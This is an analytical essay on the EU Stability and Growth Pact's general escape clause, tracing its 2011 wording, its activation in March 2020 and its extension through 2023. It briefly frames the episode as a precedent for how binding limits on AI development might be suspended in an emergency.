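# The EU's general escape clause and its fiscal councils, and what they suggest for suspending binding AI limits

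## The EU's fiscal rules, their escape clause and the fiscal councils

The general escape clause is a provision of EU law that lets all member states depart from their budget requirements in a severe economic downturn of the euro area or the EU. It belongs to the Stability and Growth Pact (the Pact), the EU's rules limiting government deficits and debt and the procedures for enforcing them. EU legislators added the clause in 2011. It was first used in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic was shutting down much of the European economy, and stayed in force until the end of 2023. It is a well-documented case of governments suspending a binding rule they had set for one another. A binding AI limit is an enforceable restriction on developing or using AI, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. If such a limit can be suspended in an emergency, someone has to decide what counts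 as an emergency, as with the EU's budget rules.

### Why a currency union limits national deficits

Countries that share a currency also share a central bank and its interest rate, but each government sets its own spending and taxes. When a government with its own currency borrows too much, the harm falls mostly on its own economy, through a falling exchange rate and rising interest rates. In a currency union, some of the harm spreads to other members. Lenders may begin to doubt their governments too, and the central bank may come under pressure to tolerate more inflation or to support the indebted government.

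The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (1997), one of the two regulations on which the Stability and Growth Pact rests, states in its preamble that the currency union needs budgetary discipline to safeguard price stability. The European Commission's *Vade Mecum* (2019), the official manual of the Pact as it stood a year before the pandemic, argues more generally that EU economies, especially those of the euro area, depend on one another so closely that coordination serves every member's interests best.

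The EU treaties put this idea into law with two limits, called reference values. A government's deficit, the amount by which its spending exceeds its revenue in a year, should not exceed 3% of GDP, the value of what the economy produces that year. Its accumulated debt should not exceed 60% of GDP. The two limits are consistent if GDP in current prices grows by 5% a year, because a government that runs a 3% deficit every year will then eventually have a debt of about 60% of GDP. If growth is only 3%, the same deficit leads to a debt of about 100%.

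Under *Council Regulation (EU) No 1177/2011* (2011), a country with debt above 60% of GDP could still comply if the excess had shrunk by an average of one twentieth a year over three years. A government with debt at 100% of GDP, 40 points too high, therefore had to cut it by roughly 2 points a year.

### The Pact's two arms in 2020

The preventive arm was meant to keep governments far enough from the 3% limit that an ordinary recession would not push them over it. Each government had a medium-term objective, a country-specific target for its structural balance, which is the budget balance excluding the effects of the business cycle and of one-off and other temporary measures. Suppose a government runs a deficit of 3% of GDP while the economy produces 4% less than it could at normal capacity. If each point of lost output costs the budget about half a point, a typical value for EU countries,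 the slump accounts for 2 points and the structural deficit is 1%. Economists have to estimate normal capacity because nobody can observe it, and any error in their estimate carries over into the structural balance.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) No 1175/2011* (2011) required euro-area countries to set an objective of a structural deficit no larger than 1% of GDP. The signatories of a separate treaty, the Fiscal Compact, committed themselves to a limit of 0.5% unless their debt was well below 60% of GDP and posed little long-term risk. A government that had not reached its objective had to follow an adjustment path towards it. The benchmark was to improve the structural balance by 0.5% of GDP a year, or by more if the country had high debt. The Commission also checked that spending, net of new revenue measures, did not grow faster than the economy's potential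 output.

A shortfall counted as significant if it reached 0.5% of GDP in one year or averaged 0.25% a year over two. The Commission then sent a warning, the Council had one month to recommend remedies, and the government had at most five months to act on them. A euro-area country that kept ignoring the recommendation might have to lodge an interest-bearing deposit, according to the European Commission's (2015) guidance on flexibility within the Pact.

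The corrective arm dealt with governments that had breached the deficit or debt limit. Its core was the excessive deficit procedure, in which the Council finds that a deficit is excessive, sets a deadline for correcting it and can move in steps towards a fine. A government had up to six months to take effective action, or three in a serious case, and normally had to end the excess in the year after the Council identified it. The fine was 0.2% of GDP plus one tenth of the gap between the deficit and the limit, capped at 0.5% in total. A country with a deficit of 5% of GDP would have owed 0.4% of GDP. The Pact applies to every member state, but only euro-area countries can face these sanctions, according to the Council of the EU's overview of the framework.

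### Who decides and who advises

The member states' finance ministers, meeting as the Council, decide whether a deficit is excessive, set and extend deadlines, and impose fines. The Commission, the EU's executive, prepares these decisions by producing forecasts, monitoring budgets, issuing warnings and recommending what the Council should do.

The Commission's recommendations carried more weight in practice than the word "recommendation" suggests. The 2011 legislators expected the Council, as a rule, to follow the Commission or explain its position publicly, an arrangement known as "comply or explain". They also reversed the voting rule for one decision in the preventive arm, the finding that a government had taken no effective action. If ministers did not adopt the Commission's finding and the failure continued, the Commission had to repeat it a month later. The finding then stood unless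 a simple majority rejected it within ten days. In euro-area cases, only euro-area ministers voted, excluding the minister of the country concerned.

No independent body had a vote. The European Fiscal Board, whose five members the Commission appoints, has advised on the EU rules since 2016. It evaluates how the EU institutions have applied the rules and advises on the fiscal stance for the euro area as a whole, meaning how far budgets should support or restrain the economy. Its current mandate, from the 2024 reform, also includes advising on extensions of the general escape clause if the Commission or the Council asks. Its mandate in 2020 did not include this task.

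Fiscal councils do related work at national level. They are public bodies, independent of the government, that assess budgets, forecasts and compliance with fiscal rules. EU law calls them independent fiscal institutions, and they have no connection with the Council of ministers. According to the European Commission's manual, a 2013 regulation gave those in the euro area a key role in preparing and monitoring forecasts and budgets and in supervising national fiscal rules. They also have a legal duty to assess whether exceptional circumstances justify a departure from a national rule. A fiscal council cannot veto a budget or suspend or reinstate a European rule, but it can publish a judgement that a government would find awkward to ignore.

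### What an escape clause is for

A budget rule without exceptions makes a deep recession worse. Tax receipts fall, unemployment spending rises, and a government that must still meet its target has to cut spending or raise taxes when households and firms are already spending less. Using the structural balance avoids part of this problem, because it excludes the automatic effect of the slump on the budget. But it generally still counts deliberate new spending, such as wage subsidies, and estimates of the cycle are least reliable in a sudden collapse. An escape clause settles beforehand when governments may depart from the rule, so that they don't have to choose between harming the economy by obeying it and openly breaking it. If governments can invoke the clause too easily, though, the rule no longer restrains them.

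The Pact had an "unusual event" provision from the start. Under the 1997 regulation, the Council of the EU could treat a deficit above 3% as exceptional if it resulted from an unusual event outside the government's control with a major impact on the public finances. The Council could also do so if the deficit resulted from a severe economic downturn, but as a rule the Commission was to accept a downturn as exceptional only if real GDP had fallen by at least 2% in a year. A government with a smaller fall could still argue its case before the Council, for instance by showing how abrupt the downturn was or how much output the country had lost relative to past trends. The 2005 reform replaced the 2% threshold with a looser test that required only shrinking GDP or a long period of very low growth.

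All of this concerned one country's deficit at a time, but the financial crisis of 2008-09 hit nearly every country at once. AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, notes that countries were exempted individually during that crisis and that a collective exemption became possible only with the 2011 reform. The European Commission's communication on the *activation of the general escape clause of the Stability and Growth Pact* (2020) says the clause was introduced because the crisis had shown the need for a coordinated, orderly and temporary deviation by all member states in a general downturn.

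The clause, the widest exception in the Pact, came in the "Six-Pack", a package of six laws that mostly made the Pact stricter and harder to evade. The package also introduced the debt-reduction benchmark, the reversed vote and new sanctions. The European Parliament described the package in *Economic governance* (2011) as part of the EU's response to trouble on sovereign debt markets, where investors had begun to doubt that some governments would repay.

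### The wording of 2011 and its gaps

The phrase "general escape clause" does not appear in the regulations. It is a label for six scattered passages, four in the preventive arm and two in the corrective arm. The main passage allows governments to leave the adjustment path temporarily when the economy of the euro area or of the whole EU is in a severe downturn, but only if doing so does not put the sustainability of their public finances at risk over the medium term (the sustainability condition).

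The same sentence contains the unusual event provision, which the legislators had now carried over into the preventive arm, and the sustainability condition applies to both provisions. The unusual event provision depends on what has happened to the member state concerned and what it has cost. When the European Commission applied that provision to the pandemic, shortly before it turned to the general clause, it proposed to exclude the budgetary impact of particular crisis measures from its assessment and to check the eligible amounts against data from the governments. The general clause instead depends on the state of the whole area's economy, and a member state can use it without showing that its own case is special.

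It was less clear how large a departure the general clause permits. In 2015 the European Commission read it narrowly, as allowing the pace of fiscal consolidation to change for all member states in a severe downturn. By 2020 the Commission described it as allowing a departure from the budgetary requirements that would normally apply, which is considerably more than a slower pace. It added that the clause does not suspend the Pact's procedures. Governments still had to submit their plans, and the Commission and the Council continued to assess them and issue recommendations.

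In the corrective arm, the clause lets the Council, on a recommendation from the Commission, revise the demands it has already made of a country in an excessive deficit procedure. The clause can cover every country at once, yet it has fewer conditions than an ordinary revision for a single country. Under the 2011 Council regulation, an ordinary revision requires that the government has already taken effective action and that ministers compare the bad news with the forecasts in their original recommendation, and it normally gives the country one extra year. The sentence on a general downturn includes none of these requirements.

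The gaps in the general clause are conspicuous because the regulations are otherwise so exact. They express deviations in quarters of a percentage point and one of the deadlines in days. For the general clause, however, they set no minimum fall in GDP and no period over which to measure it, and they do not specify whether a forecast is enough or the fall must already have happened. The only limit on duration is the word "temporarily", with no end date, review date or procedure for deactivation. The regulations also do not define "medium term" or explain how to show that a departure leaves debt sustainable. Even who makes the decision must be partly inferred, since the main passage has member states "allowed" to depart without naming who allows it. The context points to the Commission and the Council.

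The European Parliament and Council of the EU also gave no independent body a role in the escape clause. The European Fiscal Board did not yet exist, but some national fiscal councils did. In the preventive-arm regulation, the legislators provided for comparing government forecasts with those of the Commission and, "if appropriate", of other independent bodies, but they attached no such check to the clause.

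Some of this vagueness is defensible. Statisticians can confirm an annual fall in GDP only after the year is over, when permission to spend may come too late, and a closed list of emergencies drawn up in 2011 might well have omitted a pandemic. But the vagueness leaves the judgement to the two institutions that run the rules in normal times, one of which consists of the ministers whose budget limits the clause relaxes. The 2024 reform filled several of the gaps, but in March 2020 the Commission and the ministers had only the 2011 wording.

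How the clause worked in practice therefore depends on four questions. Who judges that an emergency exists? What test and evidence do they use? How long does the suspension last, and does it end automatically or only when somebody decides to end it? Do governments then return to the old requirements, or have the rules, and the debts they were supposed to limit, changed in the meantime?

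## How the clause was activated in March 2020

The Commission and the finance ministers took ten days to activate the clause. On 13 March 2020 the Commission published its first estimate of the pandemic's economic damage, and on 23 March the ministers agreed that the conditions for using the clause were met. Nobody had yet measured how much the lockdowns were reducing output, so both institutions judged the emergency by what they expected to happen.

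### From a 1% fall to a second 2009

On 13 February, the Commission still expected the EU economy to grow by 1.4% in 2020, assuming that the outbreak would stay within China and peak in the first quarter. A month later, in an annex to the Commission's *Coordinated economic response to the COVID-19 Outbreak* (2020), its economists estimated that the pandemic would take 2.5 percentage points off growth that year. They counted four kinds of damage: the slump in China, broken supply chains and absent workers, weaker demand, and firms running short of cash. That implied a fall of just over 1%, the figure the Commission quoted afterwards.

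The economists called this a stylised scenario, not a forecast. They assumed that the disease would eventually hit every member state equally hard, and that restrictions in Europe would do more economic harm than China's had. The 1% figure excludes any government response. They thought policy could do little about the slump in China or absent workers, but could offset some of the lost demand and cash shortages, which together made up just over half of the damage. They expected growth for the year to be somewhere between zero and substantially negative.

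The European Commission had that scenario but did not yet propose activating the general clause. In the main text of the same communication, it proposed to leave one-off crisis spending out of its assessments, apply the unusual event provision, and ask for less budgetary effort from countries whose economies were shrinking. It mentioned the general clause last, as a step it was ready to propose.

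The euro area's finance ministers met on 16 March with their colleagues from outside the euro. In its statement that day, the Eurogroup (2020) said it expected the economy to contract, reported budget measures of about 1% of GDP and at least 10% of GDP in guarantees and deferred taxes, and welcomed the Commission's readiness to activate the clause. It is unclear whether this amounted to a request. According to *European Commission fully opens budget floodgates to deal with COVID-19 pandemic*, a report by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, the ministers had not asked for activation and were relying on the unusual event provision. A week later a diplomat told the agency that the Eurogroup had shown the way.

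The political announcement came on 17 March, when Commission President von der Leyen promised a proposal to the Council "in the next days" after a video conference with the heads of government (*Statement by President von der Leyen at the joint press conference*, 2020). She said the economic situation had become much more serious since Friday but gave no new estimate.

The European Commission set out its case in writing on 20 March, three days after the announcement. The economic part is very short. The Commission recalled the 1% scenario and judged that worse ones had since become likely. If the health crisis lasted until early June or beyond, it wrote, the fall in activity in 2020 could be comparable to that of 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis. It gave no figure for the fall and did not explain how it had arrived at the comparison. It then concluded, without further argument,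 that the conditions for activation were met, and asked the Council to endorse that conclusion.

The ministers may have seen more evidence than the public did. Hoekstra (2020), the Dutch finance minister, told his parliament in *Brief van de Minister van Financiën* that the Commission had presented the latest economic outlook at the meeting on 23 March. But the ministers added no evidence of their own when they published their agreement.

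### A downturn that was still a forecast

The main passage of the 2011 law allows a departure "in periods of severe economic downturn", which, read literally, means a downturn already under way. The Commission based its conclusion on an "expected" downturn, and the Council of the EU's *Statement of EU ministers of finance on the Stability and Growth Pact* (2020) likewise refers to a downturn "now expected this year". Neither the Commission nor the ministers explained why an expected downturn was enough.

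There is a good practical reason for it. Governments were closing shops and schools that week and had to decide at once how much wage support to pay for. One of the first hard signs of the collapse came only on 24 March, the day after the ministers had agreed, and even that came from a survey of business conditions, not from GDP data. In remarks published by Wired-Gov, Paolo Gentiloni, the Commissioner for the Economy, reported that the euro area's purchasing managers' index, a monthly survey of companies, had dropped 20 points to the lowest level on record.

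A full forecast took another six weeks. The European Commission's *Spring 2020 Economic Forecast* (2020), published on 6 May, projected that EU output would shrink by 7.5% that year. The actual fall was more than 6%, according to the European Fiscal Board (2021). The scenario of 13 March was therefore too optimistic by about five percentage points, and the May forecast was too pessimistic by about one. The comparison with 2009 was also too mild. An article presenting the Board's findings on VoxEU (2021), a site where economists write about policy, described the contraction as the most severe since the Second World War.

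The judgement of March 2020 was therefore right by a wide margin. It is less clear which standard the Commission applied. The scenario of 13 March would have fallen short of the old 2% benchmark but could have met the looser test of 2005. Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board recommends streamlining use of EU fiscal rules escape clause* reports that the Board maintained that the Pact clearly defines a severe downturn. The Board may have had the looser test in mind, but that test is for single countries, and the Commission did not cite it when it activated the general clause.

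The Commission's behaviour suggests a higher bar, since it waited when it expected the economy to shrink by 1% and acted when it expected a contraction like that of 2009. A future Commission expecting a fall of 2% or 3% could not tell from this precedent whether to activate the clause, because nobody wrote down the threshold.

In a later text, the European Commission wrote that it had concluded on 20 March that the EU economy "was experiencing" a severe downturn. It almost certainly was, but the Commission's original finding was a conditional forecast. The difference matters for anyone who wants to use the case as a precedent, because the original finding is evidence that the institutions will suspend rules on such a forecast.

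### Nobody assessed the sustainability condition

On 20 March the Commission quoted the second legal condition, on sustainability, when it described the preventive arm but not when it described the corrective arm. It then declared "the conditions" met without mentioning any country's debt, interest costs or ability to borrow. *Dossierbijdrage T b v Ecofin 23 maart 2020* (2020), a briefing by officials preparing the Dutch position for the meeting, notes that the sustainability condition applies to the corrective arm too.

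The ministers went further and named only one condition for using the clause, a severe economic downturn. A week earlier, the Eurogroup had attached the words "while preserving medium-term sustainability" to its welcome. In their statement of 23 March, the ministers mentioned sustainability only as a reason to spend. They wanted to act decisively so that the shock would not permanently damage the economy and, through it, the public finances.

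Lucio Pench, a fellow at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, writes in *Dilemmas for the EU in deficit-financing of defence expenditure* (2025) that the EU has never turned the sustainability condition into a test that officials could apply, and that dangers to sustainability played no part in the 2020 decision. Countries with very different debts and risks all received the same permission to ignore their adjustment paths. Judging by the documents published in March 2020, he is right.

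The ministers' reasoning offers a partial defence. A collapse in output raises the debt ratio even if a government borrows nothing. If debt is 100% of GDP and GDP falls by 6%, the ratio rises to about 106%, and firms that go bankrupt will pay no taxes in the recovery. Holding governments to their old targets might therefore have made their debts less sustainable. A proper assessment that week would also have had little reliable information to draw on. According to the Council of the EU's *Video conference of economics and finance ministers, 23 March 2020* (2020), the member states were having difficulty producing any credible economic and budgetary projections.

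Neither argument explains why the Commission did not add an assessment later, when it had a forecast. The case for supporting the economy was strong everywhere, but the risk of borrowing to do so varied widely between countries. Several euro-area countries had entered the pandemic with debt ratios well above their 2007 levels. In 2020 the ratios rose by more than 13 points on average, and they rose most where they were already highest. According to the VoxEU article, bond purchases by the European Central Bank (ECB) helped to keep borrowing costs low. The absence of a debt crisis in 2020 therefore doesn't show that every country met the condition, because it was partly due to the ECB's help.

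The Commission came closest to an answer in its recommendations of May 2020. It advised governments to aim for prudent budgets and sustainable debt "when economic conditions allow", according to its press release as republished by EACCNY. In 2011, legislators had made sustainability a condition for departing from the rules, but the Commission now treated it as a goal for after the departure.

In July 2020 the European Fiscal Board found that the severity of the downturn justified activating the clause. It said governments were free to use their budgets "subject to the sustainability constraint", but did not show that anyone was enforcing that constraint. By late 2021 the criticism was sharper. The VoxEU article argued that the clause was meant to give each country some flexibility, but that the institutions had applied it as a general waiver, with no real distinction between countries.

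### A statement instead of a decision

The 2011 regulations set no procedure for activating the clause, and in March 2020 there was no precedent. According to the Dutch briefing, the Council's Legal Service advised that a written statement from ministers welcoming the Commission's communication would be enough. A communication sets out the Commission's views or plans and has no binding force of its own.

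The ministers followed this advice. They met by video conference and then adopted their statement by consensus, according to Agence Europe's *Conditions for activating general escape clause of Stability Pact are fulfilled*. The European Parliament's consent was not required, as Eurasia Review's *Commission Proposes Unprecedented Suspension Of EU's Fiscal Rules* noted when the proposal came out.

Legally, the Commission declared that the condition for using the clause was met, and the ministers in the Council said they agreed. This was quick, and it spared the ministers from negotiating a legal text during a health emergency. But in a formal decision, they would have had to address its scope. They did not specify how far a country could depart from its fiscal path or which spending qualified, and they set no end date.

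Officials described the clause in different ways. On 13 March the Commission said that it would "suspend the fiscal adjustment" recommended by the Council. A week later the Commission stressed that the Pact's procedures would continue, while von der Leyen announced on Twitter the same day that "national governments can inject as much into the economy as they need". A finance ministry that read only her post would have thought that there was no limit.

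### What continued and what stopped

The reporting cycle continued. Governments still had to send their budget plans to Brussels by the end of April. Some asked for more time, but according to Hoekstra, the Commission replied that the law left it little room to move the deadline. Ministers and the Commission agreed on a "flexible and pragmatic" approach to the plans themselves. The Commission then published its forecast and, on 20 May, its recommendations to each country.

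The figures disappeared, mainly the required yearly improvement in the structural balance. The Dutch officials had predicted before the ministers met that the Commission would demand less for 2021, or nothing. In May the Commission recommended that governments take all necessary measures to address the pandemic, sustain the economy and support the recovery. The Council issued its fiscal recommendations in July.

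A government can hardly fail to follow advice of this kind. The Pact's warnings depend on the gap between a budget and its required path, and the Commission could not measure that gap once it had dropped the path. It could still collect plans and comment on them, but it no longer had anything to enforce for countries in the preventive arm.

In the corrective arm, an excessive deficit procedure begins with a Commission report. Article 126(3) of the EU treaty requires this report when a government's deficit exceeds 3% of GDP or is about to. In May 2020 the Commission wrote reports on every member state except Romania. In the reports on France, Belgium, Cyprus, Greece, Italy and Spain, it also examined whether those countries had respected the debt limit in 2019. The Council opened no new procedures on the basis of these reports.

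The general escape clause does not explain this, because in the corrective arm it helps only countries already in a procedure, and none were when the ministers met. The Pact's separate exception for a deficit caused by a severe downturn applies only if the deficit stays close to 3% of GDP. In its spring forecast, cited by the ECB (2020), the Commission expected the euro area's combined deficit to rise from 0.6% of GDP to 8.5%, which was far too large for the exception to apply.

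The Commission and the Council cited economic uncertainty as their reason for not going further. The VoxEU article called the choice political, since the Council had customarily opened procedures for plain breaches of the deficit limit. One argument for restraint was that, under the normal deadline, a government with a deficit of 8% would have had to cut it to 3% in 2021, which would have deepened the slump. The article accepted that nobody should use the procedure to force abrupt cuts, but argued that it could still have given governments medium-term guidance and made their plans more credible.

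Unlike other countries, Romania still received annual deficit targets after the ministers had activated the clause. Its budget problem was much older than the pandemic. According to the European Commission, it had been under one significant deviation procedure after another since spring 2017. The Council's recommendations to Romania date from 3 April, eleven days after the clause was activated. They set the deficit at 3.6% of GDP in 2020, 3.4% in 2021 and 2.8% in 2022, as reported in Romania Insider's *EC: Romania should still fix excessive deficit by 2022* (2020). In May the Commission told Romania to keep to those recommendations.

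So the EU's institutions were able to run an excessive deficit procedure with numerical targets during the pandemic. They did so for the one country whose case had started earlier, and chose not to for the rest. The Commission was correct that the clause left the procedures in place. The Board, according to Agence Europe, described the result as a de facto freeze of the rules, and that is also correct.

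### Agreement on the emergency

On 20 March a national diplomat told Agence Europe that member states did not all agree about the clause. Northern governments, which had adopted large support programmes themselves, feared moral hazard: if Brussels lifted the limits unconditionally, countries might borrow carelessly, expecting others to bear some of the cost. By 23 March little of this unease was visible. Diplomats who attended that day's discussion described it as not confrontational, and Hoekstra reported broad support, including from the Netherlands.

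Northern ministers worried about the terms of the suspension, but none of these accounts mentions a minister who doubted that the downturn would be severe. The pandemic had reached every member state, no government had caused it, and each new estimate was worse than the last. Agreeing to the clause also committed governments to very little. They all received the same permission, none had to use it, and many were invoking emergency provisions in their national budget rules anyway. The same ministers found it much harder to agree once money might move between countries. Within two weeks, nine governments were calling for joint European debt and the Netherlands was opposing it.

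These conditions allowed ministers to act in ten days on a few sentences of evidence, but they also limit what anyone can infer from the episode. No reputable forecaster was predicting a mild year, and no group of countries stood to lose if the others spent more that spring, so the ministers never had to weigh competing forecasts or ask whether a government was exaggerating its difficulties. No independent body checked the Commission's finding before the ministers accepted it, and the Fiscal Board endorsed it more than three months later. Because the ministers agreed by consensus, they did not have to establish how many of them it would have taken to block the activation.

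## How the clause was kept in force until the end of 2023

The ministers set no end date in March 2020, so the clause would stay in force until somebody decided to end it. A year later the Commission chose a test for that decision and said the clause would probably lapse at the end of 2022. It then kept the clause in force for another year, although by its own account the economy had already passed the test. The clause lapsed on 31 December 2023, and the budget rules applied again.

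### A call for a review date

In its *Assessment of the fiscal stance appropriate for the euro area in 2021* (2020), published on 1 July, the European Fiscal Board approved of activating the clause but objected that nobody had indicated a review date or the conditions for leaving it. The Board urged the EU to agree on both as soon as possible. Bion reports in *European Fiscal Board recommends review of freezing of Stability Pact* that the Board suggested spring 2021 as a possible date. Its chairman, Niels Thygesen, thought the recovery should be robust enough by then for governments at least to start discussing the return of the rules.

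The Board did not want an early exit. The Commission was forecasting that euro-area output in 2021 would still be 2% below its 2019 level, and the Board warned against withdrawing support too soon. A review date is also weaker than an automatic expiry. It would have required the Commission and the ministers to re-examine the evidence on a set date and explain their decision, but the clause would have continued if they had made no decision.

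### The output test of March 2021

The Commission published its first criteria on 3 March 2021, close to the date the Board had suggested. Infections had risen again over the winter, many governments had tightened restrictions, and vaccination had just begun. *One year since the outbreak of COVID-19* (European Commission, 2021) said that the Commission could not yet say with confidence when the severe downturn would end. The Commission proposed to decide by an "overall assessment of the state of the economy based on quantitative criteria", and went through the figures it might use.

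The Pact usually uses the output gap, the difference between actual output and normal capacity, but the Commission thought estimates of the gap were too uncertain after such a large and unusual shock.

Growth rates were more reliable but could mislead. According to the Commission's winter forecast, output had fallen by about 6.5% in 2020 and would grow by about 3.75% in 2021. Such growth would normally count as a boom, but it would leave output 3% below the 2019 level.

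Unemployment had a different defect as an indicator, because governments were paying firms to keep workers who had little or nothing to do. The European Commission's communication *Economic policy coordination in 2021* (June 2021) reports that these schemes had supported up to 32 million jobs. The unemployment rate rose only from 6.5% to 7.2% between the end of 2019 and the end of 2020, despite the worst contraction since the war.

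The European Commission made the level of output compared with the end of 2019 its "key quantitative criterion". It credited the Fiscal Board with suggesting this approach the previous July. Under the winter forecast, output would return to its end-2019 level in the second quarter of 2022, in both the EU and the euro area. On that basis, the Commission gave a preliminary indication that the clause would continue through 2022 and end as of 2023.

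The choice of measure could change the clause's end date by years. A test based on growth would have ended it in 2021, when output was still well below its pre-pandemic level. A test based on the pre-crisis trend would have kept it in force much longer. Before the pandemic, the Commission had expected growth of 1.4% in 2020. At that annual rate, output in mid-2022 would have been about 3.5% higher than at the end of 2019, so an economy that had only regained its old level would still have been more than 3% below trend. The Commission did not expect a return to trend before the end of 2022.

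The level test falls between the two. Its advantage is that anyone can check it against published GDP figures, but it is less clear how binding it was. The Commission referred to output "in the EU or euro area" without saying which would decide if they recovered at different times. More importantly, output was the main criterion in an overall assessment, so other considerations could outweigh it.

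"We don't have a set of rules on this matter", Commissioner Gentiloni said, according to Agence Europe, and he called the communication an initial attempt to determine the criteria. The European Policy Centre's *Steady as she goes*, however, read it as a commitment to keep the clause until output recovered, and welcomed the certainty this gave budget authorities. If that reading was right, governments could predict the end of the clause from an output forecast, but on Gentiloni's account they would also have to guess what else the Commission might consider.

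Ministers raised no public objection. The Eurogroup welcomed the communication, and Commission Vice-President Valdis Dombrovskis reported "broad support" from ministers (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Dombrovskis at the informal ECOFIN press conference*).

In the same communication, the European Commission said that the risks of withdrawing support too early were greater than those of keeping it too long. That was a reasonable view in a winter of lockdowns, when interest rates were near their lower limit and the central bank could do little more. But it also meant that the Commission would tend to resolve any doubt in favour of continuing.

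### Exit rules proposed to the European Parliament

Economists writing for the European Parliament at about this time also wanted the exit to depend on economic conditions, but with stricter or more varied terms. Martin and Ragot (2021) argued that it should be "state-dependent, not time-dependent", meaning that the EU should set conditions for leaving the clause rather than a date. They proposed that the EU leave only after it had both regained its pre-crisis level of GDP per person or of employment and agreed on a reform of the Pact.

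Their economic condition is close to the Commission's. GDP per person takes longer to recover than GDP where the population is growing, and employment is a flawed measure because wage-subsidy schemes can keep it high while production is low.

The reform condition is a much bigger departure. The practical argument for it is that the debt benchmark would have been severe for governments that came out of the pandemic with much more debt. A government with debt at 150% of GDP would have had to cut it by roughly 4.5 points a year. But the law allows the general clause only in a severe economic downturn, and whether legislators have agreed on a reform is not evidence of one. The condition would also have given any government that liked the suspension a reason to stall the negotiations. The reform was not complete until 2024, so Martin and Ragot's rule would have kept the clause in force even longer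 than the Commission did.

Luisa Lambertini, an economics professor at the Swiss university EPFL, proposed that each member state leave the clause when its own output gap or real GDP returned to its pre-pandemic level, according to the abstract in EPFL's *Desactivation of the SGP general escape clause?*. She also wanted to redesign the medium-term objectives to account for each country's debt and the difference between its interest rate and its growth rate. A country's debt ratio falls more easily when its growth rate is higher than its interest rate.

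Differences in how quickly countries were recovering gave her proposal some support. In March 2021 the European Commission expected some member states to be close to their old output by the end of that year and others to remain below it even at the end of 2022. A single date for all of them would be too late for some and too early for others. Martin and Ragot also wanted their conditions to apply country by country.

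Her two measures can give different answers. If the pandemic permanently destroyed 2% of a country's capacity, its output gap would return to normal while output was still 2% below its old level. The country would then leave the clause under the output-gap measure but stay in it under the GDP measure. A country that stagnated for domestic reasons could also remain exempt for years under the GDP measure.

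The law also presents an obstacle, because the general clause depends on the economy of the euro area or the EU as a whole. Once the whole area has recovered, a country that lags behind has to rely on other provisions. The Commission promised to use "all the flexibilities" of the Pact for such countries. According to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, the European Parliament called for using the unusual event provision for individual countries if the general clause ended before the reform was ready.

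### June 2021: an earlier recovery, the same end date

The European Commission had promised to apply its test to the spring forecast, and by then the outlook had improved. On 2 June 2021 it wrote that the EU would probably regain its end-2019 output around the fourth quarter of 2021, and the euro area in the first quarter of 2022. It now expected every member state to reach its end-2019 level by the end of 2022. It concluded that the conditions for continuing the clause in 2022 and deactivating it as of 2023 "are met".

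In three months, the EU's expected recovery had moved two quarters earlier, but the planned end of the clause had not changed. If the Commission had applied the output test mechanically, the EU would have met it before 2022 began. The Commission did not explain why the earlier recovery made no difference.

There were some reasons to wait a few more months. Governments would write their 2022 budgets in the autumn of 2021, before anyone could confirm that output had recovered, and the euro area would pass the test a little later than the EU. A new variant of the virus could still upset the forecast. According to Agence Europe's *Return to normal application of EU fiscal rules*, Dombrovskis said that the recovery remained uneven and uncertainty high. These reasons also show that the Commission was already treating the test as a rough guide, a year before the war in Ukraine gave it a new reason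 to do so.

The Fiscal Board did not object to the outcome. The European Commission's *The European Fiscal Board assesses the appropriate fiscal stance* (2021) summarises the Board's June report, in which the Board recommended withdrawing the crisis measures gradually and thought the budgets expected for 2022 appropriate. By the autumn it was more worried about the process. Agence Europe reports that the Board complained that elected officials, fiscal councils and financial markets did not know when or how the EU would reapply the rules, and that it wanted deactivation of the clause to be based on independent economic analysis.

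### May 2022: the test is met and the clause continues

Output recovered roughly on schedule. The European Commission's *2022 European Semester*, a communication of 23 May 2022, reported that the EU economy had regained its pre-pandemic level in the autumn of 2021 and that the Commission had expected a long and robust expansion before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In it, the Commission proposed to keep the clause in force for the whole of 2023.

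The exact quarter of recovery matters little here. Statisticians revise GDP figures for years, and a revision can easily move a turning point by a quarter, but only a very large one would have put output below its 2019 level in 2023, the year for which the Commission wanted to extend the clause. The Commission estimated that the EU economy had grown by 5.4% in 2021 and expected it to grow by 2.7% in 2022 and 2.3% in 2023. If output was 100 in 2019 and fell by a little over 6% in 2020, these rates put it at about 99 in 2021, between 101 and 102 in 2022, and about 104 in 2023.

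The distance between passing the test and ending the clause grew with each decision:

| Commission's decision | EU output back at its end-2019 level | Planned end of the clause | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | second quarter of 2022 (forecast) | end of 2022 | about six months |
| June 2021 | around the fourth quarter of 2021 (forecast) | end of 2022 | about a year |
| May 2022 | autumn of 2021 (estimate) | end of 2023 | about two years |

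The European Commission repeated that output relative to its pre-crisis level was the key quantitative criterion, but it based its conclusion on the war, unprecedented rises in energy prices and continued disruption of supply chains. Because of these, it wrote, the state of the economy "has not returned to more normal conditions".

The phrase "more normal conditions" comes from the Commission's communication of March 2021. The Commission wrote then that the economy would need time to return to such conditions, and it chose the output test to establish when that had happened. In 2022 it treated "more normal conditions" as a separate requirement. Normality, unlike output, has no agreed measure, and an economy at the edge of a war could fail that requirement for a long time.

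The Commission also argued that the decision should take account of governments' need to be able to respond to the economic effects of the war, a consideration that had not been part of the test. Keeping the clause, it said, would give them "space" to react promptly. This argument concerns what might happen, whereas the law refers to periods of severe downturn. The Commission reconciled the two by declaring that the EU was "not yet out of" such a period, citing uncertainty and the risks to the outlook. By that reasoning, the downturn of 2020 was still going on, even though output had recovered and the Commission was forecasting growth for both years.

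In March 2020 the Commission had also acted on an expectation, but it had expected output to collapse. In May 2022 the forecast was for growth, and a contraction was only a risk. Gentiloni acknowledged that extending the clause was different from activating it. "We are in a different environment", he said, according to Agence Europe's *Continued freezing of Stability Pact does not change fiscal stance*.

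### The case for another year and the case against it

The Fiscal Board published its opinion in June 2022. Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises continuation of freeze on Stability Pact into 2023* reports that the Board was not convinced the extension was needed. According to the European Commission's summary of the report, *The European Fiscal Board assesses the appropriate fiscal stance* (2022), the Board observed that the Commission itself had acknowledged that the conditions it had set earlier no longer held. The Board expected growth to stay positive and warned that a broad expansion of budgets would add to inflation and make the ECB's work harder. It recommended moderately restrictive budgets for 2023, with aid for vulnerable households.

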